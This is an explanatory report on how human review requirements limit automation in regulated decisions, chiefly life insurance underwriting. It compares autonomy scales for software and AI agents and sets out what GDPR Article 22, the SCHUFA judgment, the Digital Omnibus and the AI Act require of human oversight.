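# How human review requirements limit automation in regulated decisions

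## Automated decisions and the places where a human can stand

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out without a person deciding the individual case. Insurers, lenders, employers and public agencies use such systems to decide who gets a policy, loan, interview or benefit. Wrong decisions can seriously harm people, so some laws and regulators require human review of certain decisions, and firms often add review voluntarily. How much of the process can stay automated under a review requirement depends on what the reviewer must do and when. Approving every case before it takes effect requires much more work than responding to complaints.

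A life insurance application passes through most of the places where a person could step in. The central task is underwriting, in which the insurer decides whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. It promises to pay a sum if the customer dies while covered, and must set the price long before it knows whether it will have to pay. So it sorts applicants into risk classes, groups whose members it expects to die at similar rates, and charges each class accordingly.

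Traditional underwriting involves a physical exam, doctor's notes, blood and urine tests, and a wait that can last a few months, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a reference page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body in which American state insurance regulators work together. Accelerated underwriting lets some applicants skip the exam. The insurer uses outside records and predictive models instead, and the wait can drop to hours. An accelerated application is not necessarily automated, because an underwriter may still make the decision from the more limited file.

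### One application, from intake to appeal

Suppose a 45-year-old teacher applies online. She takes tablets for high blood pressure and gave up smoking four years ago.

*How does the underwriting process work?*, a help page for agents from the online life insurance seller Ethos, describes a form that changes as an applicant fills it in. Her answers about medical history trigger further questions while software analyses them in real time. The software then picks a product, avoiding cover she would probably not get. A human agent can sit beside her as she applies, or an interviewer can phone her. If the software never shows her a product, it has in effect turned her away from it, but the insurer would not record this as a refusal. A human who reviews refusals would therefore probably never see her case.

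Next, the insurer pulls her prescription history, her driving record and her file at the Medical Information Bureau, an exchange through which life insurers share information from earlier applications. The tablets show up in these records. A working group's draft report, NAIC (2021), lists less obvious inputs to some models, including purchasing history, social media and behaviour learned through cell phone use, and warns that insurers may mistake correlation for causation. Its example is a young couple who have no gym membership but may exercise on their own. Software gathers such data far faster than people can. The people who can have a role at this stage are the examiner who draws blood, if the case needs it, and anyone who notices that a record is wrong or belongs to somebody else.

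Then the insurer assesses the risk. Companies told the working group that they mainly use models either to triage applicants, sending those who fail back to traditional underwriting, or to score applicants and sort them into risk classes. In triage, according to an article in Reinsurance News (2019), a human underwriter typically steps in for applicants with negative indicators. The teacher's blood pressure could be one such indicator.

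Newer research systems go further than scoring. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a design in which one AI agent drafts a recommendation, another criticises it, and a controller passes the case to a person if the outputs fail to converge. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), which uses synthetic small-business applications, found agents most valuable where straight-through processing is most fragile. The industry uses that term for handling an application from submission to decision without human involvement, but the paper's design still leaves nuanced or high-impact decisions to people.

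The decision can be to offer cover at the standard price, offer it at a higher price, refuse it, or refer the application to an underwriter. An adverse decision is one that refuses a person something or gives worse terms. According to the NAIC draft, presenters said that human underwriters would review adverse decisions, while some programs would issue policies on the model's recommendation alone. USAA, an American insurer, tells customers that being declined for instant coverage sometimes means only that they won't get an instant answer. In many such cases, it says, the application moves to traditional underwriting, which makes the automated refusal a referral in practice.

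The awkward case is an approval that is also an adverse decision. Software might issue the teacher a policy immediately, but in a more expensive class than she would have qualified for after a blood test. A firm that sends only declined applications to underwriters will miss such cases.

Software can produce a notice letter in seconds, but the content is harder to automate. The draft recommends that insurers be able to give the consumer the reasons for an adverse decision and all the information behind it, which takes some work when a model combines dozens of variables. A person can check the letter before it goes out or explain it to the consumer afterwards.

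A human reads the file again on appeal. TruStage, another insurer, suggests that rejected applicants ask for details and consider appealing if the company relied on incorrect or outdated information. If the pharmacy record listed someone else's insulin, the teacher could ask the insurer to correct it during the appeal.

Human review can also happen after the insurer issues the policy. Munich Re's *Accelerated Underwriting* describes the post-issue audit, in which the insurer obtains a doctor's statement or health record. If the audit finds a material misrepresentation, the insurer can rescind (cancel) the policy. According to the Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel's *Life Insurance*, the company may also investigate the cause of death and review the application if the policyholder dies within an early "contestable" period. A person may therefore not review an instantly approved application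 until the policyholder's family makes a claim.

### Gates and switches

Writers describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define the human's role causally, by asking whether the process would produce a decision if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is a necessary link and the role is constitutive. If it would, but the human can prevent, modify or override the result, the role is corrective. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

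The test separates cases that look alike. Suppose an underwriter studies each file and lets it pass. If the policy cannot be issued without her sign-off, she is a gate, however routine signing has become. If it would have been issued anyway, she is an unused switch. Scales of autonomy, which rank systems by how much they do without a human, can place "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human vetoes" next to each other, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two.

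Prior review is the gate. A human decides or approves the case before the decision takes effect, and in the meantime the applicant waits.

Under monitoring, decisions take effect automatically while a human watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux count correction as real-time if it can come before the decision takes effect, even after some delay, and they give the example of a firm that releases decisions only after batch review. But if no decision goes out until the reviewer releases it, the reviewer is a gate by their own test. The arrangement is monitoring only if the batch goes out at a set time whether or not anyone has looked at it. The human also needs enough time to intervene. Baum and Laux point out that nobody can veto a car's emergency braking in the moment, though a person can adjust its trigger distance beforehand. An insurance policy issued within minutes is uncomfortably close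 to the braking case, unless the insurer builds in a pause.

Review on request means that a human reconsiders an automated decision when the affected person asks. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of Jane, who phones her insurer and asks for a human to reconsider the automated decision that shaped her contract. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the same sequence, in which a person objects to a machine's decision and a human then inspects it and considers altering it.

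This form of review fits the scheme a little awkwardly. It is corrective, since the decision stands unless someone acts. But Baum and Laux's real-time correction comes before a decision takes effect, and their periodic review changes only later decisions, whereas Jane's call can change the decision about her after it has taken effect. It also depends on Jane, because no human reviews the decision if she never learns that software priced her policy or gives up in the phone queue.

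Humans can oversee the whole system instead of intervening in single cases. They study results across many cases and then adjust the model, the rules or the range of applicants that the software may handle. They can also set those boundaries in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task from the layers of people who oversee it. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch for problems such as changes in a model's accuracy over time, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. One person may hold several of these roles.

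Life insurers have a rather well-developed form of systemic oversight. In a random holdout, as the reinsurer SCOR describes it, the company takes an applicant who has qualified to skip the medical requirements and puts her through full underwriting anyway. Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting* names holdouts and post-issue audits as the two leading random methods for checking a program. The insurer compares the risk class from the fast route with the class from the full one, and from the mismatches it estimates "mortality slippage": how much higher deaths will run than full underwriting would imply, because the fast route put people in the wrong class. For the teacher, landing in the holdout sample means a blood test and a longer wait. For the insurer, her case is a measurement. (Insurers call these methods monitoring, although nobody is watching decisions as they go out.)

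A single program can contain all of these arrangements, so a label such as "human in the loop" may fit some of its decisions but not the program as a whole. In the programs that presenters described to the NAIC working group, an underwriter had to review adverse decisions before they took effect, but in some of those programs no underwriter reviewed the applicants whom the model approved.

A person who serves as a gate may also do no good. Baum and Laux call someone an "overseer" only if they are prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene when necessary, which excludes a person who clicks "approve" on everything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies their taxonomy to a working system under periodic review, states more bluntly that a gate people routinely pass provides no oversight.

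### Counting decisions and counting hours

People often confuse two measures of automation. The automation rate is the share of decisions that take effect without a human deciding or approving the individual case. Labour saving is the fall in human working time compared with handling every case by hand.

Some invented numbers show how far apart they can be. An insurer receives 100 applications. Eighty are simple and take an underwriter 10 minutes each; twenty are complicated and take two hours each. By hand that makes 3,200 minutes of work. If software takes over all the simple ones, the automation rate is 80 percent, but the insurer has saved only 800 minutes, a quarter of the total. So long as the remaining cases take as long as before:

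labour saving = automation rate × (average hand time of the automated cases ÷ average hand time of all cases)

Here that is 0.8 × (10 ÷ 32), or 0.25. Any extra time people spend on audits and appeals reduces this figure. If software instead prepares every file, halving the work, but an underwriter still decides each one, the labour saving is 50 percent and the automation rate is zero.

Some insurers use a version of the second arrangement, though not necessarily in those proportions. Davis (2026), in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*, interviewed Mike Maletsky, a vice president at the specialty insurer Hiscox, who said the firm uses AI to cut busywork and handle more business while an underwriter still says yes or no. Rosanes (2026), in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, reports a similar pattern in a survey of senior commercial underwriters,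 who use AI largely for administration.

An organisation's automation rate can also exceed its labour saving if it moves the freed hours to other work. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) studied this with medical cases, where an algorithm decided some cases and the doctors' effort moved to the rest. This combination outperformed both the algorithm alone and the doctors alone. An insurer that moved all its freed hours to the remaining cases would report a respectable automation rate but no labour saving, and might be right to do so.

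### What the law allows, what the system can do, what the firm chooses

A human may still handle a case for three reasons: the law requires it, the system can't handle the case well enough, or the firm prefers a human even though neither of those applies. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar "trilemma" of technical feasibility, legal and ethical legitimacy, and economic viability. The firm's preference covers more than economic viability, though, since a firm may keep a person on work it could profitably automate, out of caution or concern for its reputation.

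The teacher's application can run into any of the three. NAIC notes that for some applicants the available data will not be enough to evaluate the risk, so they still need the full process with its exam. This is a limit of the system that changing the law would not remove. The firm's choice shows in how many people it accelerates. Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*, a study of holdouts and audits, found that programs accelerating a larger share of eligible applicants tend to have higher slippage. An insurer can accelerate more applicants if it accepts more misjudged risk, so the share it accelerates is partly a commercial decision.

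In practice, the reasons for human review overlap. Maletsky presents the human yes or no as Hiscox's operating principle, which makes it a choice, but he also argues that specialty risks differ too much for full automation, which is a claim about capability. The limits can also affect the same people. An applicant with a worrying or patchy medical record is hard for a model to classify, and she is also more likely to be refused, a decision that a rule or company policy reserves for a human. Even if a regulator dropped the rule, the same underwriter might still review her file.

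When a customer asks a shop's support chatbot where a parcel is, by contrast, the software identifies the order, looks up the courier's tracking record and replies. Nobody assesses a risk or sets a price, and there is no adverse decision to explain. If the answer is wrong, the customer will usually find out within days, and an appeal means asking for a human agent. There is little here for legal review duties to apply to, so how much of the work people still do depends mostly on whether the chatbot can reach the right records and how many staff the shop wants to pay. That changes if the parcel is lost and the customer wants her money back, because a person or the software then has to decide whether to refund her, and a refusal would leave her worse off.

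## Scales for describing how much a system does on its own

A shop that says its chatbot "handles refunds" could mean that the chatbot drafts a reply for an employee to send, or that it pays customers without an employee reviewing the payment. Since the 1970s, engineers have built scales to distinguish such arrangements, and each step on a scale is called an autonomy level. Level 4 on one scale can describe the same arrangement as level 2 on another, so the number means little without the name of the scale.

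### From ten levels to four functions

One of the oldest scales comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operator on the surface peers through murky water and the signals arrive late, so it helps if a computer does part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour in ten levels. In simplified form:

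1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
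10. It decides and does everything, ignoring the human.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer leaves open, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. Baum and Laux's line between a gate and a switch falls between levels 5 and 6, but on the scale that step is no bigger than the one from 8 to 9, which an applicant would probably never notice.

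The ten levels also mostly describe choosing and acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) adds the work that comes before, rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a profile instead of a single rating. Software that fetches the teacher's prescription history and estimates her risk, but leaves the price to an underwriter, rates high on gathering and analysis and low on decision. An older kind of program, in which a clerk types in the answers and a fixed table of rules sets the price, has nearly the opposite profile.

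Parasuraman and colleagues meant the profile to help designers choose what to automate, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an underwriter who now reads a summary of doctors' notes instead of the notes themselves has a different job and can make different mistakes.

### Who takes over, and when

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of the engineering standard usually known as J3016, defines six levels of car automation, based partly on who drives when the system can't. Level 0 is no automation. At levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while the driver supervises continually. At level 3, the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person has to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. Level 4 is also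 limited to defined conditions, but nobody needs to take over to keep things safe. Level 5 covers all conditions in which humans can drive.

The undersea scale has nothing quite like the takeover rule, which the standard calls "fallback". The table of levels in an older edition, SAE International (2016), has a column for who performs the fallback. At level 3 that is a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must be able to drive and to notice a request to intervene. Another column covers the "operational design domain", the conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds or hours of daylight. The joint international version, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives as examples a level 3 feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and a level 4 feature for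 a marked-out city centre.

Both ideas carry over to insurance. An accelerated underwriting program's operational design domain might be applicants under 50 who want less than a certain sum, and its fallback is the underwriter who receives everyone else. She has much more time than a driver. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, the person at level 3 may get at least a few seconds to prepare, while an insurance application can sit in a queue for a week. The applicant has no cover in the meantime, but the wait doesn't cause a crash, so an insurer can rely on human fallback far more easily than a carmaker can.

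SAE International assigns levels of driving automation according to a feature's design rather than observed behaviour. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver", and is neglecting it. The 2016 edition adds that a feature's level can't be determined by observing the car, because it depends on what the maker expects the person to do. By the same logic, an underwriter who signs every file without reading it still has the role of approving them, and the level of her insurer's program doesn't change.

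The standard has inspired plenty of "autonomy levels" for other kinds of software. It lists "autonomous" among its own deprecated terms.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale for AI agents, which it defines as software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, such as clicking through websites. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. To make the levels easier to compare, it uses the same hypothetical agent throughout, with the same model, tools and computer. At every level, the user asks the agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

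At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and does much of it, and the agent helps when she asks. It suggests search terms, summarises a report, or completes a line of code. It may propose an action but carries it out only if she agrees.

At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which she edits directly, and they divide the tasks and work at the same time. She might have the agent do the reading while she analyzes the data. She can take over the agent's part whenever it goes wrong, such as by inventing references.

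At level 3, the person acts as a consultant. The agent leads for long stretches and asks for their expertise and preferences. The person can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to edit its output or take control.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only for a failure it cannot resolve, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs sign-off. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4 with the format of a final report. A level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants, while a level 4 agent chooses casual bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

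At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision. She can read its activity logs, but her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments or when the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

The scale has no obvious place for Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where the system goes ahead unless someone vetoes. A person monitoring the system this way falls between an approver, who has to consent before the system acts, and an observer, who can only shut down the whole system.

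*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes using the levels in "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and operating environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or request a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. If the developer changed the model, tools or environment, the certificate would lapse until renewed, though renewal could be faster for small changes.

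An insurer could use such a certificate to show that its underwriting software never goes beyond level 4, but the level alone would not show how many decisions the software makes without an underwriter. If the insurer doubled the maximum sum for which the software may issue policies on its own, far more decisions would go out with no underwriter involved, and the software would still be at level 4. To reflect this change, the certificate would have to record the limits on what the software may decide, as J3016 does with its operational design domain. The proposal leaves room for this, since it ties the certificate to a specification.

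### A scale written for insurers

*How Autonomous Is Your AI?*, an article from the consultancy Datos Insights, adapts the driving levels to insurance. At level 1, "assisted", the AI makes suggestions and a human triggers every action, as with a chatbot that suggests answers to common questions or a tool that completes underwriting notes as someone types. At level 2, "guided", the AI plans several steps and proposes a course of action, but a human must approve each consequential step. For example, a system might assemble an underwriting package with risk scores and recommended terms, which the underwriter approves before the insurer is bound.

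Level 3, "semi-autonomous", systems carry out tasks within set boundaries and escalate the rest. For example, software might handle a simple claim from the first report to payment. At level 4, the AI runs a whole domain while humans monitor it and step in only for exceptions. It might watch for too many insured properties in one area and adjust prices, with a weekly underwriting review. At level 5, the AI sets its own subgoals without real-time oversight.

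Separating a system's ability to reason from its permission to act is useful. Datos Insights compares a level 2 system to a new underwriter who analyses risk well but has no authority to commit the company. Insurers already think about some employees this way.

Level 5 is less well founded. Datos Insights calls it "largely theoretical" in insurance and cites regulation and fiduciary duties (obligations to act in someone else's interest) as barriers for critical decisions. Those are reasons an insurer might not be allowed to run such a system, but they don't describe what the system does, and a scale should be able to describe an illegal arrangement. The consultancy also suggests, without giving figures, that car glass claims could move from level 2 to level 3 or even the low end of 4, while mid-sized commercial property should stay at 2 for now.

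### Two systems on two scales

Suppose a life insurer's software collects an applicant's records, assigns a risk class and prepares an offer. If the offer is at the standard price, the software issues the policy. If the software proposes a higher price or a refusal, an underwriter sees the finished file and must accept or reject the proposal.

The teacher applies. The software finds the blood pressure tablets, proposes a more expensive class, and stops. The underwriter says yes. For Datos Insights this is level 2, and very nearly its own example. For Feng and colleagues it is level 4, because the software planned and did all the work and came to a human only for a signature. The underwriter, the file and the button are the same. Datos Insights ranks the system by what it may do without permission, while Feng and colleagues rank it by how little the human has left to do. (If the underwriter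 could rewrite the terms herself she would be closer to a collaborator, level 2, and the two scales would give the same number more or less by accident.)

A healthy 30-year-old applies next and has a policy within minutes. Datos Insights would call this level 3, since the software finished the job within its boundaries and would have escalated the case otherwise. On the scale of user roles, the program stays at level 4 because, as a whole, it involves people only when it has to. That level covers both the teacher's policy, which a person signed, and the 30-year-old's, which no one signed. The automation rate, however, depends on whether a person signed.

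The shop's chatbot tells customers where their parcels are, pays refunds of up to $50, and passes larger claims to an employee, who takes over the chat. Even its answers about parcels are hard to place on the Datos Insights scale. Datos Insights puts a chatbot that suggests answers at level 1, which fits well if an employee reads the suggestion and decides whether to send it. But the shop's chatbot answers customers directly, so the only human involved is the customer who triggers the answer, and nobody at the shop sees it.

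The five roles have the same difficulty. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. She asks each question and decides what to do with the reply, so she looks like an operator, which puts the chatbot at level 1. The role of the shop's employees would put it at level 5, because they can at most read the logs. The small refunds are easier to place on the Datos Insights scale. They are at level 3, because the chatbot acts within a limit and escalates requests above it. On the scale of user roles, their level again depends on whether the user is the customer waiting for a $30 refund or the employee, who is never told about it.

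### What a single number hides

A common objection to all such levels is that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the system does. In one hypothetical insurance program, software gathers the records and proposes a price, and an underwriter approves the price. In another, a clerk approves the list of records to request, and the software then sets the price and issues the policy. Both programs could be called level 4 because each has a human approver, even though a person approves every adverse decision in the first and none in the second.

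Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters which step is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* compared ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a human operator and a computer. Performance was significantly worse when the two generated options together than when either did so alone. Joint work falls in the middle of a scale from manual to automatic, so one would expect its results to fall in the middle too. When the computer selected among the options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The task was not underwriting, so the study does not show that underwriters and software should never draft options together. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single number can predict how well people and software will work together.

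The objection seems right, at least for regulated decisions. A rule about who may refuse an applicant applies to the decision step, and an average over all the steps doesn't show how automated that step is.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs. They illustrate this with a hypothetical research agent that stays the same at all five levels of autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but could still run unsupervised.

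A firm can limit a capable system's autonomy by making it wait for a human signature. It can also grant a system more autonomy than its capability justifies. An insurer could remove its underwriters from a mediocre program, which would then be highly autonomous but bad at its job. J3016 rules this out by treating the entries in its table as minimum capabilities, so a car that can't handle its own fallback is not at level 4. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy a firm can sensibly grant, and the firm chooses a level below that limit or recklessly exceeds it.

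Asking for help also takes capability, because an agent must first recognise which actions are consequential. It could easily miss, for instance, that approving an application at a higher price is consequential. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

The separation is less clear in assisted evaluation, the test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main ones, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. They prefer this test to inspecting the agent's code, which shows little about how users and agents interact.

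But this result depends heavily on capability. A better model can raise the level even if the developer doesn't change when the agent asks for help, and a poor system would get a low level even if a firm lets it run unsupervised. Assisted evaluation therefore estimates how much autonomy an agent could use competently, not how much the firm has given it. If a system passes the test without help but an underwriter must still approve its decisions, the reason is probably the law or the firm's own choice.

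### Five roles at four steps

The most workable scale for regulated decisions combines the roles from Feng and colleagues with the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues. From here on, the roles belong to the people who act for the firm, not to the applicant or customer, and each role applies to one step of a decision:

- An operator does the step herself and calls on software when she wants it.
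- A collaborator shares the step with the software and can change its work.
- A consultant gives advice while the software does the step.
- An approver must say yes before the software's result takes effect.
- An observer can read the records and switch the system off, but the step goes ahead without her.

The life insurer and the shop then look like this:

| Step | Policy at standard price | Higher price or refusal | Refund up to $50 | Larger refund |
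|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Observer | Observer | Observer | Observer |
| Analysis | Observer | Observer | Observer | Operator |
| Decision | Observer | Approver | Observer | Operator |
| Action | Observer | Observer | Observer | Operator |

A case counts towards the automation rate if the firm's people only observe both the decision and the action. The rate can't be calculated from the table alone, because it also depends on how many cases fall in each column. The labour saved depends on every row and on how long the people in each row take.

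An employee who can stop a single policy during a ten-minute delay is an observer with a veto, a qualification that restores Sheridan and Verplank's level 6. A consultant at the decision step is really an approver if the software may not go ahead against her advice. If it may, she has not decided or approved anything, and the decision is automated.

Review on request happens after the last row. If the chatbot refuses a $30 refund and the customer complains, the employee who reopens the case is an operator at the decision step of a new decision. The chatbot's refusal still counts as automated because it had already taken effect.

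## What European and British law requires of human review

European and British law rarely requires an insurer to have an underwriter approve every policy. Software alone may accept, price or refuse an applicant if the insurer has a legal ground for automating the decision and the applicant can reach a person afterwards. An insurer that can't or would rather not meet those conditions can have an underwriter consider each case before the decision takes effect, but the underwriter must do enough that the decision no longer counts as automated.

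Most of the rules on human review are in two EU laws and one British one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly any use of information about identifiable people. After leaving the EU, Britain kept a version, usually called the UK GDPR, and amended it in 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses.

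### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a ban in principle, so an insurer that breaks the ban is at fault even if the applicant never objects.

Refusing someone life cover would normally be significant enough. A premium increase of two euros a month probably wouldn't be, nor would the shop chatbot's refusal of a $30 refund. But the article applies to favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. An instant acceptance creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so the article may well cover the decision to accept a healthy 30-year-old. If so, an insurer that sends only refusals and higher prices to an underwriter would still need a legal ground for its automated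 acceptances.

Article 22 lifts the ban in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This review is free and happens on request, and the firm normally has a month to respond. The GDPR doesn't describe what the person who intervenes must do, but only reading the software's answer to her over the phone hardly counts as intervention.

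Insurers have the most trouble with the word "necessary". An underwriter could decide nearly any application, so one can argue that automation is never necessary. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a firm has to show that no less intrusive method would work. The authorities also accept that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. A company that sells thousands of travel policies a day therefore has a decent argument from volume, while one that sells forty large life policies a week would struggle to make it.

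Life and health insurers face a further restriction because health information is one of the GDPR's "special categories" of sensitive data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the teacher from the earlier example applied in France or Ireland, the fact that she takes tablets for high blood pressure would be health data, so the contract exception wouldn't be enough by itself. The insurer could ask for her consent, but consent has to be free, and it is hard to call it free if the insurer turns away everyone who withholds it. It is safer to offer a human underwriter as an alternative, even a slower one, which means keeping some underwriters.

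National law can add exceptions. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer automate a decision about benefits under an existing policy if it grants the person's request, and the decision may use health data. This exception doesn't cover refusals, although a separate provision covers some that are based on fixed fee scales for medical treatment. Neither provision covers underwriting, because an applicant doesn't have a policy yet.

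### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid the ban by having software produce a score and leaving the last step to an employee. The case, C-634/21, is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency.

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

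A court in Wiesbaden put the question to the Court of Justice. It had found that banks almost always refuse loans to consumers with low scores. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored.

The reasoning is that the opposite answer would have left a gap. Someone who receives an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant would have to ask the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency knows, but it would have no obligation to her under Article 22.

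The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to insurance. Suppose a data company sells life insurers a mortality score, and their underwriters refuse nearly everyone who scores below a certain number. By the court's reasoning, the data company has already made the decision and needs an exception of its own. It has no contract with the applicants, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a" data controller (the organisation that determines why and how to use the data), so the insurer's contract may count.

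The court gave no threshold for "strongly". Refusal in almost all low-score cases was enough, but it is unclear whether the test would still be met if underwriters departed from the score a fifth of the time. The most obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the human changes the system's proposed outcome. A low rate is ambiguous, because underwriters would seldom override a very good model even if they studied every file. An insurer that builds its own model also differs from SCHUFA because it doesn't pass a score to another company. For that insurer, the dispute is more likely to be about whether its underwriters are meaningfully involved.

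### The attempt to loosen the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The article would have listed the conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also have counted as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

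For insurers, the new test of necessity matters much more than the new tone. The test would have removed the argument that automation can't be necessary because underwriters could make the decisions. The proposal kept the right to human intervention, so customers could still have asked for a person to intervene after a decision. It also kept the restriction on health data, so motor and home insurers would have gained more than life insurers.

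The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 from its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but later brought part of them back. Its compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrites the article again and restores the "right not to be subject" wording alongside the exceptions, the right to human intervention and the limits on sensitive data.

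Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the clarification about contracts had moved to recital 38. Recitals explain a law and can influence how courts read it, but they aren't binding in the way its articles are. Barczentewicz, whose organisation had lobbied for bolder reform, calls this clarification the Commission's most useful one and regrets the move. An insurer could still cite the recital in a dispute, but its case would be weaker than if the same sentence were in the article.

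EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Its wording on Article 22 may differ from the May draft, because the package kept changing over the summer. In May, for example, the Council had reduced a legal basis for developing and using AI to a recital. By October it was an article again, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

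The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. For now, the original Article 22 applies, which uses the word "necessary" without qualification.

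### The AI Act and the power to override

The AI Act's requirement applies more narrowly. *Regulatory Framework Applicable to AI Systems in the Insurance Sector*, a factsheet from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), explains that the act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list doesn't include motor, home or commercial insurance, or a life insurer's support chatbot, provided the chatbot doesn't assess or price anyone.

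Article 14 is about how the system is built. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough;
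- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing in this list requires a person to confirm each result. Article 14 requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database, and not for life insurance pricing. The user of a biometric system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

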